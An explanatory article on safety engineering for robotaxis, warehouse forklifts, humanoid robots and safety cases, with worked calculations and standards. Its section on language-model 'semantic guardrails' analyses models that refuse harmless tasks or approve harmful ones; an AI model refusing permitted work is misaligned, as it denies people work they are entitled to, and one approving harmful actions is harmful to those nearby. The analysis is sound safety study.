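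Waymo suspended service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it also removes some checks that Waymo once thought necessary. More staff would also help, but most would be idle on an ordinary day. Neither measure helps a car that loses its connection while waiting inside a junction. Such a car needs a time limit after which it moves to a safer place on its own, if its sensors can confirm that the way is clear.

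### How officials responded

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on March 2, 2026. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. Axios put Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000, so SFCTA's figure may count some cars twice. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

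Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, who in one case waited almost an hour. City officials said that removing the cars was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews for this. It declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, which outsiders would need to know to estimate how quickly a queue of requests would form.

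LexisNexis (2025) reports that Koopman and another safety researcher, Missy Cummings, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, and argues that regulators should know what a remote helper may authorise, how the company logs it and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists dealings with emergency responders as a possible chapter. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

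### What the rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations use the term "mitigated risk condition", which doesn't imply that the risk is as low as possible. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the vehicle must reach this condition automatically if the system relies on a person to take over and that person doesn't respond.

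The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how to get there or where to stop. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and lists the lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking spot as possible places. This flexibility is sensible because the best place depends on which parts of the vehicle still work, but it also means that a stop in a live traffic lane can count as a success.

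The same gap affects reporting. Developers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way. The requirement may therefore not cover a car that stops in front of a fire engine. A separate proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have the guidance state that a vehicle leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over.

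## Warehouse and factory robots

A driverless warehouse truck can usually stop safely wherever it is, so its main protection can be much simpler than a robotaxi's. The conventional design uses a safety-certified laser scanner that can stop the truck without relying on the software that steers it.

### Laser scanners and protective fields

The scanner sweeps a laser beam across a flat plane, usually at about shin height, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers program it with protective fields, zones around the truck that must stay empty while it moves. If anything enters the active field, the scanner switches off two redundant output signals, and a safety controller cuts power to the drive and applies the brakes. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, because a pallet in the field stops the truck just as a leg does. This process doesn't involve the navigation software,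 so the truck stops even if that software is directing it to continue.

A field must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance. Suppose a truck reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 1 m/s². From 2 m/s it needs 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 m to stop, but from 0.5 m/s it needs about 0.23 m. With one long field, the truck could never approach a shelf, so the safety controller switches to shorter fields as the truck slows. The speed measurement must therefore be as dependable as the scanner. If a faulty wheel sensor read 0.5 m/s when the truck was moving at 2 m/s, the controller would select a field more than 2 m too short.

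A flat detection field can miss someone leaning into the truck's path above the beam. It also can't prevent a collision with someone who steps out from behind a rack when the truck is too close to stop.

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. Sharif points out in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) that the 2023 edition lists autonomous mobile robots as an example of these trucks. The standard requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before a rigid part hits them, and it sets PL d for the detection function. Under the standard, the site operator also divides the floor into zones according to who may enter and how much room people have to get out of the way. Where a truck passes too close to a wall for a person to stand clear, or has to suspend detection to pick up a load, the site needs other measures, such as a very low speed, warnings or a fence.

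### What ISO 10218:2025 changed for robot arms

ISO 10218 applies to industrial robot arms. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine because many hazards depend on the tool it holds and the job it does (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application, including the work cell around the robot.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to prepare, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It spells out functional safety requirements that the 2011 edition left implied, and it sorts robots into classes, each with its own requirements and test methods. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit can bypass its safety protection.

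The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for collaborative operation. A traditional cell keeps people out with a fence, and the robot stops when someone opens the gate. In a collaborative application, people and robots share a space. A worker may guide the arm by hand, the robot may slow down or stop to keep its distance from people, or designers may limit the force of any contact.

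ISO 10218-1 does not cover the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a driverless truck or another mobile platform. Engineers have to combine it with a standard such as ISO 3691-4 and look for hazards that neither machine has alone, such as the arm reaching beyond the truck's protective field while the truck is moving.

### Calculating a separation distance

When a robot protects people by keeping its distance, the gap must cover everything that can happen before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed designers usually assume, while the robot moves towards the person at 1.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 s.

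| Part of the gap | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Robot moves before it starts braking | 1.5 × 0.2 | 0.30 m |
| Robot brakes | ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 | 0.38 m |
| Allowances for measurement error and reach | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | about 2.0 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the required distance. Every extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.31 m, which matters for camera systems because they need time to process images. If a heavy load doubles the stopping time to 1 s, the required distance rises to about 3.2 m. With the original stopping time of 0.5 s, it would be about 3 m for a person running at 3 m/s.

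A fixed distance for the stop command can be too short if the robot is moving fast. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* describes a preview application in which cameras on the building measure the distance between a person and a humanoid robot. The robot gets a command to slow down when the person is less than 2 m away and to stop at less than 1 m. The robot in the calculation above needs 2 m to stop in time, so a stop command at 1 m would come too late. With the same reaction time, braking and allowances, it could stop in time from 1 m only if it were moving slower than about 0.6 m/s.

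The reference program that receives these commands also collects them for 100 ms before it acts on the most cautious one. If this delay is added to the 0.2 s, the highest safe speed falls to about 0.36 m/s. The integrator, the company that installs the system, therefore has to recalculate the distances for each robot.

### Force and pressure limits

A robot arm that works beside a person can't keep 2 m away, so designers can instead allow contact and limit how hard the contact is. ISO/TS 15066 introduced limits for each part of the body on both the total force and the pressure at any point.

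The force limits depend on whether the person can move away. For the chest, the 2016 specification allows 140 N if the robot pins the person against something and 280 N in a brief impact. For the face, it allows 65 N of pinning force and no impact.

To find a safe speed, designers can treat the body as a spring. The energy of the impact, ½*μv*², goes into compressing the spring, which stores *F*² ÷ 2*k* at a force *F*. Setting these equal gives

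*v* = *F* ÷ √(*μk*),

where *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass *μ* is the product of the two moving masses divided by their sum. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. For an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg, *μ* is 400 ÷ 50 = 8 kg, so the highest permitted speed is

280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s.

The arm also has to stay within the pressure limit. Pressure depends on the shape of the tool, so a robot that is safe with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a screwdriver. A force of 100 N over a rounded pad of 4 cm² gives 25 N/cm². The same force on an edge of 0.25 cm² gives 400 N/cm², about twice the pinning limit for the back of the hand.

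Contact limits are of little use for forklifts. For a 3-tonne truck, the same formula gives a speed of roughly 0.28 m/s, well below walking pace. Even at that speed, the truck could pin someone against a wall with far more than 140 N. Forklifts have to avoid contact altogether, so the rules for when they may switch off the scanner that prevents it are very important.

### Muting a forklift's protection inside a trailer

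Inside a lorry trailer, the walls and cargo are so close that they fall within an automated forklift's protective field, the area its sensors monitor for obstacles. The forklift then moves very slowly or stops. One solution is muting, which temporarily suspends the protective function under defined conditions.

Muting is common in factories. Where pallets leave a robot cell through a light curtain, sensors can detect a pallet and suspend the curtain's protection for the few seconds the pallet takes to pass. Designers arrange the sensors so that a walking person is unlikely to trigger them. Under ISO 13849-1, adding a muting function must not reduce the protection below its required performance level.

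NVIDIA proposes a different way to decide when muting is safe. Its Outside-In Safety Blueprint, launched in June 2026, is reference software that uses cameras mounted around a building to supervise robots. The cameras can see around obstructions that block a robot's own sensors. In NVIDIA's main example, they control the protection of a forklift loading a trailer:

1. A neural network finds and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images.
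2. Software reports when a person enters or leaves a marked area around the trailer door, and when a person or forklift crosses a virtual line at the entrance.
3. Another program combines reports from different cameras and marks or discards those that arrive too late.
4. A state machine, a program that follows fixed rules, sends the forklift a command to mute its protection or restore it.

In NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the state machine mutes the protection if the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the trailer or the marked area. Otherwise, it restores the protection. The state machine can run on IGX Thor's safety island.

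### What integrity does "area clear" have?

The safety island is designed for SIL 3, but this doesn't give the "area clear" signal the same integrity. The island receives reports that originate in the neural network, not the images themselves. These reports pass through software on the main processor, and the island's commands travel back through the main processor to the forklift. If the reports are wrong, the island can apply its rules correctly and still mute the protection while someone is in the trailer.

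Sharif, who co-founded the robot safety company 3Laws, recommends combining intelligent perception with a deterministic "safety kernel". The Blueprint follows that pattern, and its weak point is the connection between perception and the kernel.

The "area clear" decision also depends largely on not having detected anyone. A light curtain's muting sensors respond to a pallet that is present, whereas the Blueprint treats the trailer as empty when its count of people inside, based on crossings of the virtual line, is zero. If two workers walk in side by side and the detector registers only one, the count returns to zero when either leaves, and the forklift can mute its protection with the other worker still inside. Failing to count someone out only slows the work, because the protection stays on.

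Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the detector is at usage level A1 because it is part of a safety function and its output leads to automatic decisions. NVIDIA says the Blueprint provides documentation support for the technical report, but its guides give no miss rate or integrity level for the "area clear" signal.

Suppose someone enters the area once an hour while the forklift's protection is muted, and the detector persistently misses one person in 10,000, as in the earlier pedestrian example. The forklift would then operate near an undetected person at a rate of roughly 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is a hundred times the PL d upper limit for dangerous failures of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

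The comparison is inexact because performance levels concern failures of the control system, not misses by a working detector, and because not every missed person would be hit. Matching the PL d figure would still require either a detector that misses only one person in a million or a site where people enter only once every 100 hours. To show the one-in-a-million miss rate with 95% confidence, the company would need about three million independent entries without a miss.

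### What happens if the detector misses someone

Suppose a worker follows the forklift into the trailer to free a jammed pallet, and the detector misses the worker. The count stays at zero and the protection stays muted. The forklift's own scanner might detect the worker's legs, but it can no longer stop the forklift. The navigation software might avoid the worker, but it isn't designed as a safety function. The worker may also have no room to step aside in the trailer.

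If the cameras could only slow or stop the forklift, the scanner would still protect anyone they missed, so adding them could improve safety even with a mediocre detector. But when the cameras can also switch the scanner off, failing to detect a person can remove both layers of protection at once.

A more conservative design could guard the trailer entrance with a certified light curtain or scanner. After the forklift had entered, anyone crossing the line would switch the forklift's protection back on. A worker would first have to look inside the trailer and press a reset button outside it to confirm that nobody was there. This would take more time and hardware, but the "area clear" signal would not depend on a neural network. The cameras could still warn of people approaching.

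### When cameras or messages fail

The Blueprint includes a monitor that checks whether the camera images are usable. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the monitor learns each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour during installation. It then reports problems such as a blocked or foggy lens, poor lighting, corrupted video or a lost connection. At start-up, it treats every camera as untrusted until it receives a run of healthy images from that camera.

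None of these checks would reveal a missed person, who hardly affects the brightness or sharpness of the whole image.

According to NVIDIA's launch post, the forklift's protection comes back on when a light fails or steam obscures a camera. In the technical guides, however, the state machine discards reports from a camera that the monitor has marked invalid. The guides list the loss of all safety-relevant cameras, not just one, among the faults that force the safe state. By that logic, if the protection is already muted and the only camera covering part of the marked area fogs over, the state machine may ignore a report of someone entering there and leave the protection muted.

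A second monitor, which checks the perception software, has a similar weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, when this monitor finds a fault, the state machine logs incoming reports but neither acts on them nor commands a safe state. NVIDIA labels the monitor a preview and warns against using it to trigger a safe state.

Lost messages can also make a trailer appear empty. The program that receives the detector's reports silently drops malformed ones, so if software versions don't match, the only sign may be that no events appear.

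Some communication faults do force the safe state, but detection can be slow. The reference program on the forklift's side expects regular signals from the state machine. By default it reports a fault after ten misses, counting the first after 5 s and each of the others after a further 5.5 s. That takes

5 + 9 × 5.5 = 54.5 s,

in which a forklift moving at 1.5 m/s could travel about 80 m. The separation example allowed 0.2 s for the whole reaction.

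An integrator could fix much of this by making permission to mute the protection expire unless the state machine renews it several times a second. If the connection broke, the protection would then return almost at once. The error pin on NVIDIA's automotive computer works on the same principle. This would not help when the system fails to detect a person in a trailer, because the state machine would treat the trailer as empty and keep renewing permission.

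After a fault, the state machine stays in its safe state until it receives a release request, then resets its memory. It can check that the faults have cleared but not whether the work area is empty, so NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that nobody is in the trailer or the marked area before they request release. However, restarting the receiving program automatically sends a release request, which the state machine accepts if the fault has cleared, even if nobody has looked inside. If the reset also returns the count to zero, a worker who has been in the trailer since before the fault is no longer counted when the forklift next enters.

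### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes the trailer-loading example as a safety concept "successfully inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German inspection and certification company. *Robot Safety* doesn't state which standard the inspectors applied, what integrity level they considered or whether they tested the detector's miss rate. Inspecting a concept normally means judging whether a planned design could meet its requirements, so it doesn't establish that a finished installation meets them.

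When NVIDIA launched the Blueprint, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and its safety software for certification readiness, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. Version 1.3 of the Blueprint is an early-access release, and NVIDIA warns that some features should not be used in production.

In *Getting Started*, NVIDIA also expects integrators to adapt the state machine to their own equipment and safety policies, so what a warehouse installs may differ from the inspected concept. Camera positions, lighting and working habits vary between sites. Before a warehouse lets the cameras mute a forklift's protection, it needs evidence of how often the detector misses people at its own loading dock.

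## Humanoid and legged robots

The emergency stop on a factory robot arm cuts power to the motors, and brakes then hold the joints still. This protects people because the floor supports the arm's base. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting power makes it fall, possibly onto someone nearby.

Joint brakes can't always stop a humanoid from falling. They hold the robot rigid, but it stays upright only if its centre of mass is above its feet when the brakes lock, and in the middle of a step it often isn't. A four-legged robot is easier to stop safely because it can keep three feet on the ground while it moves the fourth, and its body has less far to fall.

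### The energy of a fall

The energy that a fall releases is the robot's weight multiplied by the height its centre of mass drops. Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall to the floor releases

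129 × 9.81 × 0.905 ≈ 1,150 J.

The table's values are for an unloaded robot, modelled as a stiff, uniform rod that pivots at its feet. A full load of 22.7 kg, held a metre above the floor, would add about 220 J.

| Tilt from upright | Distance of head from feet, along the floor | Speed of head | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.9 m | 2.7 m/s | 150 J |
| 60° | 1.6 m | 5.2 m/s | 570 J |
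| 90° (on the floor) | 1.8 m | 7.3 m/s | 1,150 J |

The contact limit of 280 N for a brief impact on the chest corresponds to about 1.6 J in the spring model used for robot arms. A falling Digit would release nearly a hundred times as much energy by the time its head reached someone standing 0.9 m in front of it. Only part of that energy would go into the person, and a robot whose joints went limp would crumple and land closer to its feet, but the gap is still too large for contact limits to make a fall acceptable. The person would also have little time to get out of the way, since the rod reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds from a lean of 5°.

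Most humanoids are lighter than Digit 5. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE study group's report, puts the average current model at 163 cm and 66 kg. By the same estimate, a robot of that size would release about 530 J in a fall. According to the study, all but two makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A soft cover would spread the force of an impact over a larger area, but the robot would still be heavy enough to trap someone underneath it.

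### Ways to stop without falling

A category 0 stop cuts power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under power and then cuts it. The humanoid robot Digit uses a category 1 stop, and its motors stay on until it has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. If the robot is still standing when the power goes off, it falls, so it first has to sit, kneel or lean on something that can hold it.

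Sitting down takes time and depends on much of the equipment that may have failed. The legs, battery, motor controllers and balance sensors all have to work until the robot is down, so it must be fail-operational for those few seconds, like a driverless car heading for the hard shoulder. If a knee motor has seized, a controlled descent may be impossible. The robot also has to detect what is behind and beneath it, because it could sit on someone's foot or on a crouching person.

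A faster response is to stop the arms while the legs continue to balance. This suits situations where a person has reached into the robot's work area, since the arms are the immediate danger. But a humanoid also uses its arms to balance, and freezing them suddenly while they carry a heavy box could tip it forward. The robot can also still fall while it is standing. If engineers trained the balance software by reinforcement learning, a state that is meant to be safe depends on a learned component.

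Keeping people far enough from a humanoid protects them no matter what has failed. Suppose the robot walks towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 s to detect them and needs another second to come to a balanced stop. It covers 0.8 m in that time, while the person, approaching at 1.6 m/s, covers 2.1 m. Adding 1.8 m in case the robot falls towards the person gives a separation of 4.7 m.

However, the person may keep walking after the robot has stopped. If the robot needs two more seconds to sit, the person covers a further 3.2 m, so the robot must start responding when they are about 6 m apart to be seated before the person reaches it. In a warehouse, someone can step out from behind a rack much closer than that. Fences avoid this problem because they don't depend on detecting anyone, but they prevent the robot from working among people.

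Designers can also put the humanoid's upper body on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, so the robot can use an ordinary emergency stop. A heavy load held high could still tip it over. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls legged humanoids less predictable than wheeled ones and a bigger risk near people. Legs are worth this risk only where the work requires them, such as on stairs or in spaces too narrow for a stable base.

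### Standards for robots that balance

Existing standards don't fully cover robots with actively controlled stability at industrial sites. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Companies were already using these robots when ISO wrote the proposal.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, with or without arms. "Industrial" here refers to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The document doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully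 controls, or hazards from severe conditions such as those in freezers. A planned second part will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace.

In mid-2026, the document was a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means ISO had opened it for comment within the committee. It still needed a wider vote and final approval. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication would come around mid-2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027. If both schedules hold, Agility will be selling a humanoid for shared workplaces before the standard is published.

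The IEEE study group looked at a wider range of uses, including hospitals and homes. Prather and Keller identify three gaps: how to classify humanoids by risk, how to test their stability, and how to guide their physical and psychological interaction with people. They consider stability the most significant barrier to deployment. According to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards*, the group wants new tests, as well as measurements that a robot can take as it moves, such as tracking its centre of mass. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather also calls for tests of how robots fall.

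Such a test might push a standing robot with increasing force, then record when it falls, how far it reaches and whether it softens the impact. A buyer could then compare two robots, and an engineer could base a separation distance on measurements instead of a model of a falling rod. The study group's report sets no pass marks. It recommends that ASTM, another standards body, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds.

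China issued its own standards system for humanoid robots in 2026. Such a system is mainly a plan for which standards to write, so robot makers still need the individual standards to find out what their products must do.

### Digit, from barriers to shared space

Agility Robotics changed the safety equipment on its Digit robot as it moved the robot from the laboratory into customers' buildings. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller.

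Agility Robotics next put a safety controller inside the robot. This dedicated industrial computer acts as a checker that can intervene if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The robot now also makes a category 1 (controlled) stop when communication fails. The company added one emergency-stop button to the robot and another to a wireless handset.

Agility concluded that these measures were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. Every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers in an enclosure called a workcell. In a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

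Agility's Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers by detecting people and keeping a safe distance from them, an approach the company calls cooperative safety. Its human-detection software runs on IGX Thor, NVIDIA's robot computer. The robot is meant to avoid the person, stop or sit down, depending on the situation. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, its independent safety controller can intervene without a connection to the cloud software that coordinates the fleet.

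McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* quotes Agility's chief executive as saying the company has solved cooperative safety. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective, with the first customers due to get the robot in the first half of 2027. The second description is better supported, because all of the company's experience with customers so far comes from robots behind barriers. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility argues that developers should measure how well safety-related AI performs and monitor it in service, but the article doesn't give a figure for how often Digit's detector misses people.

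A rough calculation shows how much that figure matters. Suppose 500 robots each encounter 50 people per shift, and each person spends 10 seconds within reach of a fall. That is about 69 hours of exposure per shift. If a standing robot falls once in 1,000 hours, one will fall within reach of a person about every 14 shifts. If each robot detects all but one person in 10,000 and always sits down before those people come within reach, only the undetected people are exposed, and such a fall happens about once in 144,000 shifts.

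The second figure is too optimistic because it assumes that falls and missed detections are independent. A fault in a shared battery could disable the detector and the legs at the same time. A person who bumps into the robot also makes a fall more likely, and the robot has often detected that person too late or not at all.

Equipment outside the robot can help with late detection. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a maker of robot safety systems, on a handset that lets a supervisor stop a robot and on sensors that detect what the robot cannot. A sensor at the end of an aisle could give Digit the extra seconds it needs to sit. Such equipment should only be able to make the robot more cautious, unlike the cameras in the trailer example, which could mute the forklift's own protection.

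### Robots in the home

A factory can train its workers, mark the floor and keep children out. At home, a toddler may crawl behind the robot or hold on to its leg, and an older person may be too slow to move away. A robot that sits down to protect an approaching adult could injure a child or a pet on the floor. Nobody carries out a new risk assessment when the home changes, for example when the family buys a rug.

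For some household tasks, a robot also cannot keep its distance from people. Prather and Keller give the example of helping an elderly person out of bed, which they consider beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. If the robot stops halfway, it has to keep supporting the person, so it cannot safely cut power or let go. Its safe state depends on the person's position as well as its own.

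ISO 25785-1 won't apply in homes. For robots outside industry, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and its revision extends the scope to service robots in general. Prather and Keller want an accepted safety standard for all humanoids before companies deploy them around the public or untrained people. They also warn that a human-like shape encourages people to expect a robot to understand more than it does, which makes misuse at home more foreseeable.

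Agility plans to enter homes last, after industry, retail and healthcare. The argument for gathering safety evidence in controlled workplaces first is reasonable, although it also suits Agility, whose customers are factories and warehouses. That evidence will only partly apply to homes, because a detector tested on standing adults in a well-lit warehouse may do much worse at detecting a child under a blanket.

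Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid developer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct and best-documented complaints, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

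A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel's allegations were false and that the company had dismissed him for poor performance. Figure had not yet filed a response in court when Kalil described the case in *'Skull-Cracking Force'*. Kalil also quotes a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach" and said it had designed what he believed was the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market. The post doesn't settle the dispute, because a robot can have a safe battery and dangerously strong arms. A machine of this size could plausibly fracture a skull, but the complaint alone can't establish whether Figure ignored the risk.

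### Judging whether a task is harmful

Robots that take spoken or written instructions create hazards that have little to do with force. Such a robot could stay far below every contact-force limit and avoid every collision, yet still put peanut biscuits in the lunchbox of a child with an allergy, hand someone the wrong pills or leave a plastic bag in a cot. Lowering the limits wouldn't help, because the danger comes from what the objects are and who will use them.

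A semantic guardrail limits a robot's actions based on the meaning of its task. It judges whether an instruction or planned action would be harmful in the situation, and it can make the robot refuse or ask a question. For many years, engineers had no practical way to build one. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) describes how roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't program Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws were in English. Language models can now interpret such rules. Sermanet and colleagues write a set of rules, which they call a constitution, in ordinary language and place it at the start of the model's instructions.

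ASIMOV is a set of test questions in text and images, with some scenarios taken from real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its first robot models of that name, measures alignment as the share of cases in which a model's verdict of safe or unsafe matches human judgement. The general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version adapted for robots performed similarly, which suggests that much of the ability comes from general knowledge about the world.

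The wording of the rules also matters. Sermanet and colleagues measured an alignment rate of 68.7% with one computer-generated constitution. After software amended the rules, the rate rose to 80.6%, but the model still disagreed with people in about one case in five. These results date from March 2025, and newer models probably do better. The error rate on these test questions also isn't the rate a household would experience.

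An alignment rate combines two kinds of error, allowing harmful tasks and refusing harmless ones. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks, a model could score 80% by allowing 40 harmful tasks and refusing no harmless ones, or by refusing 40 harmless tasks and allowing no harmful ones. A robot using the first model would be dangerous, while one using the second would only be annoying. A safety argument needs the miss rate, the share of harmful tasks the model allows, for each kind of harm. It should also give more weight to missing a peanut allergy than to missing the risk of a scratched table.

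*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the model reasons about whether an action is safe before acting, follows policies on respectful dialogue with people, and triggers lower-level physical safety systems, such as collision avoidance, when necessary. An updated benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, also tests whether models understand how severe an injury could be and an action's possible consequences.

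A model that answers such questions correctly may still act unsafely. If the camera doesn't show a child behind the sofa, for example, the model may approve a task it would otherwise have refused. With a constitution in the prompt, the model also checks its own plans against the rules, so one misunderstanding can affect both the plan and the check. A second model could check the plan instead, but it may share the first model's training data and blind spots.

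The physical layers therefore have to work even when the semantic layer misjudges a task. Approving a task should never raise a force limit, shorten a separation distance or switch off human detection. The robot's safety controller should also be able to stop the arms without waiting for a language model, which may take too long to respond.

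## Safety cases, certificates and legal approval

A robotaxi developer can have fault rates for its computers, test results for its pedestrian detector and a working fallback, and still not know whether the whole car is safe enough to carry passengers. A safety case combines such evidence into one argument. UL 4600, the standard for evaluating autonomous products, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). British regulators were already requiring safety cases from chemical plants in the 1980s.

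### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the backup computer can stop the car if the main one fails". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one with evidence, and often draw the result as a tree.

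The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Even five hundred test reports don't show that a car is safe unless someone explains why those were the right tests.

Most safety arguments make their conclusion likely but do not prove it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, when true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. An argument can therefore become unsound even if the car does not change. For example, an argument that assumes there are no schools on the route becomes unsound when a school opens there.

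### A small safety case for a robotaxi

Suppose a company's main claim is that its robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, except in snow or dense fog. It could support this with five smaller claims:

| Claim | Main standard | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions don't create unreasonable risk | ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, fault trees, tests with injected faults | A power supply that both computers share |
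| The car drives safely when nothing has malfunctioned | ISO 21448 | Tests of known triggering conditions, road driving to find unknown ones | Too little test driving in rain |
| The learned detector finds people reliably enough | ISO/PAS 8800 | Results on 30,000 different people, analysis of the data | Labels that leave out the same people in training and testing |
| Attackers can't take control of the car or disable its protection | ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity | Threat analysis, attempts to break in | A stolen key for signing software updates |
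| The company runs the service safely | UL 4600 | Maintenance records, drills with remote staff | Too few staff for a city-wide power cut |

The claims depend on one another. If the ASIL D checker gets pedestrian positions from the learned detector, the first claim relies on the third. An attacker who can change the software can invalidate all of them.

Putting the claims together can also reveal that a part is not good enough even though it passed its own test. Wagner and Carlan's framework assigns a share of the permitted risk to each branch of a fault tree. Suppose the company accepts at most one serious collision with a person per million hours of driving, and allots a fifth of that, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, to people whom the detector persistently misses. A car has to brake for someone in its path once every 100 hours, and the test on 30,000 people supports a persistent miss rate of one in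 10,000. The rate of dangerous misses could then be as high as

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is five times the detector's share and uses up the entire budget. The calculation is cautious, because some of the people the detector misses would get out of the way. If a lidar detector catches 99% of them, the rate falls to 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within the share.

This kind of budget doesn't work for security. Hardware faults occur at a fairly steady rate, but a software flaw can stay harmless for years until someone uses it to attack every car in the fleet at once.

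### What UL 4600 requires and leaves out

UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case must address without prescribing a design. According to UL, the topics include risk analysis, testing, software tools, data integrity, the product's life cycle and its interaction with people who aren't driving it. Developers may omit topics that don't apply to their vehicle. Wagner and Carlan describe the standard's method as prompting engineers with questions such as "Have you considered this?" These prompts help with hazards that even experienced engineers might overlook, such as a passenger opening a door in traffic.

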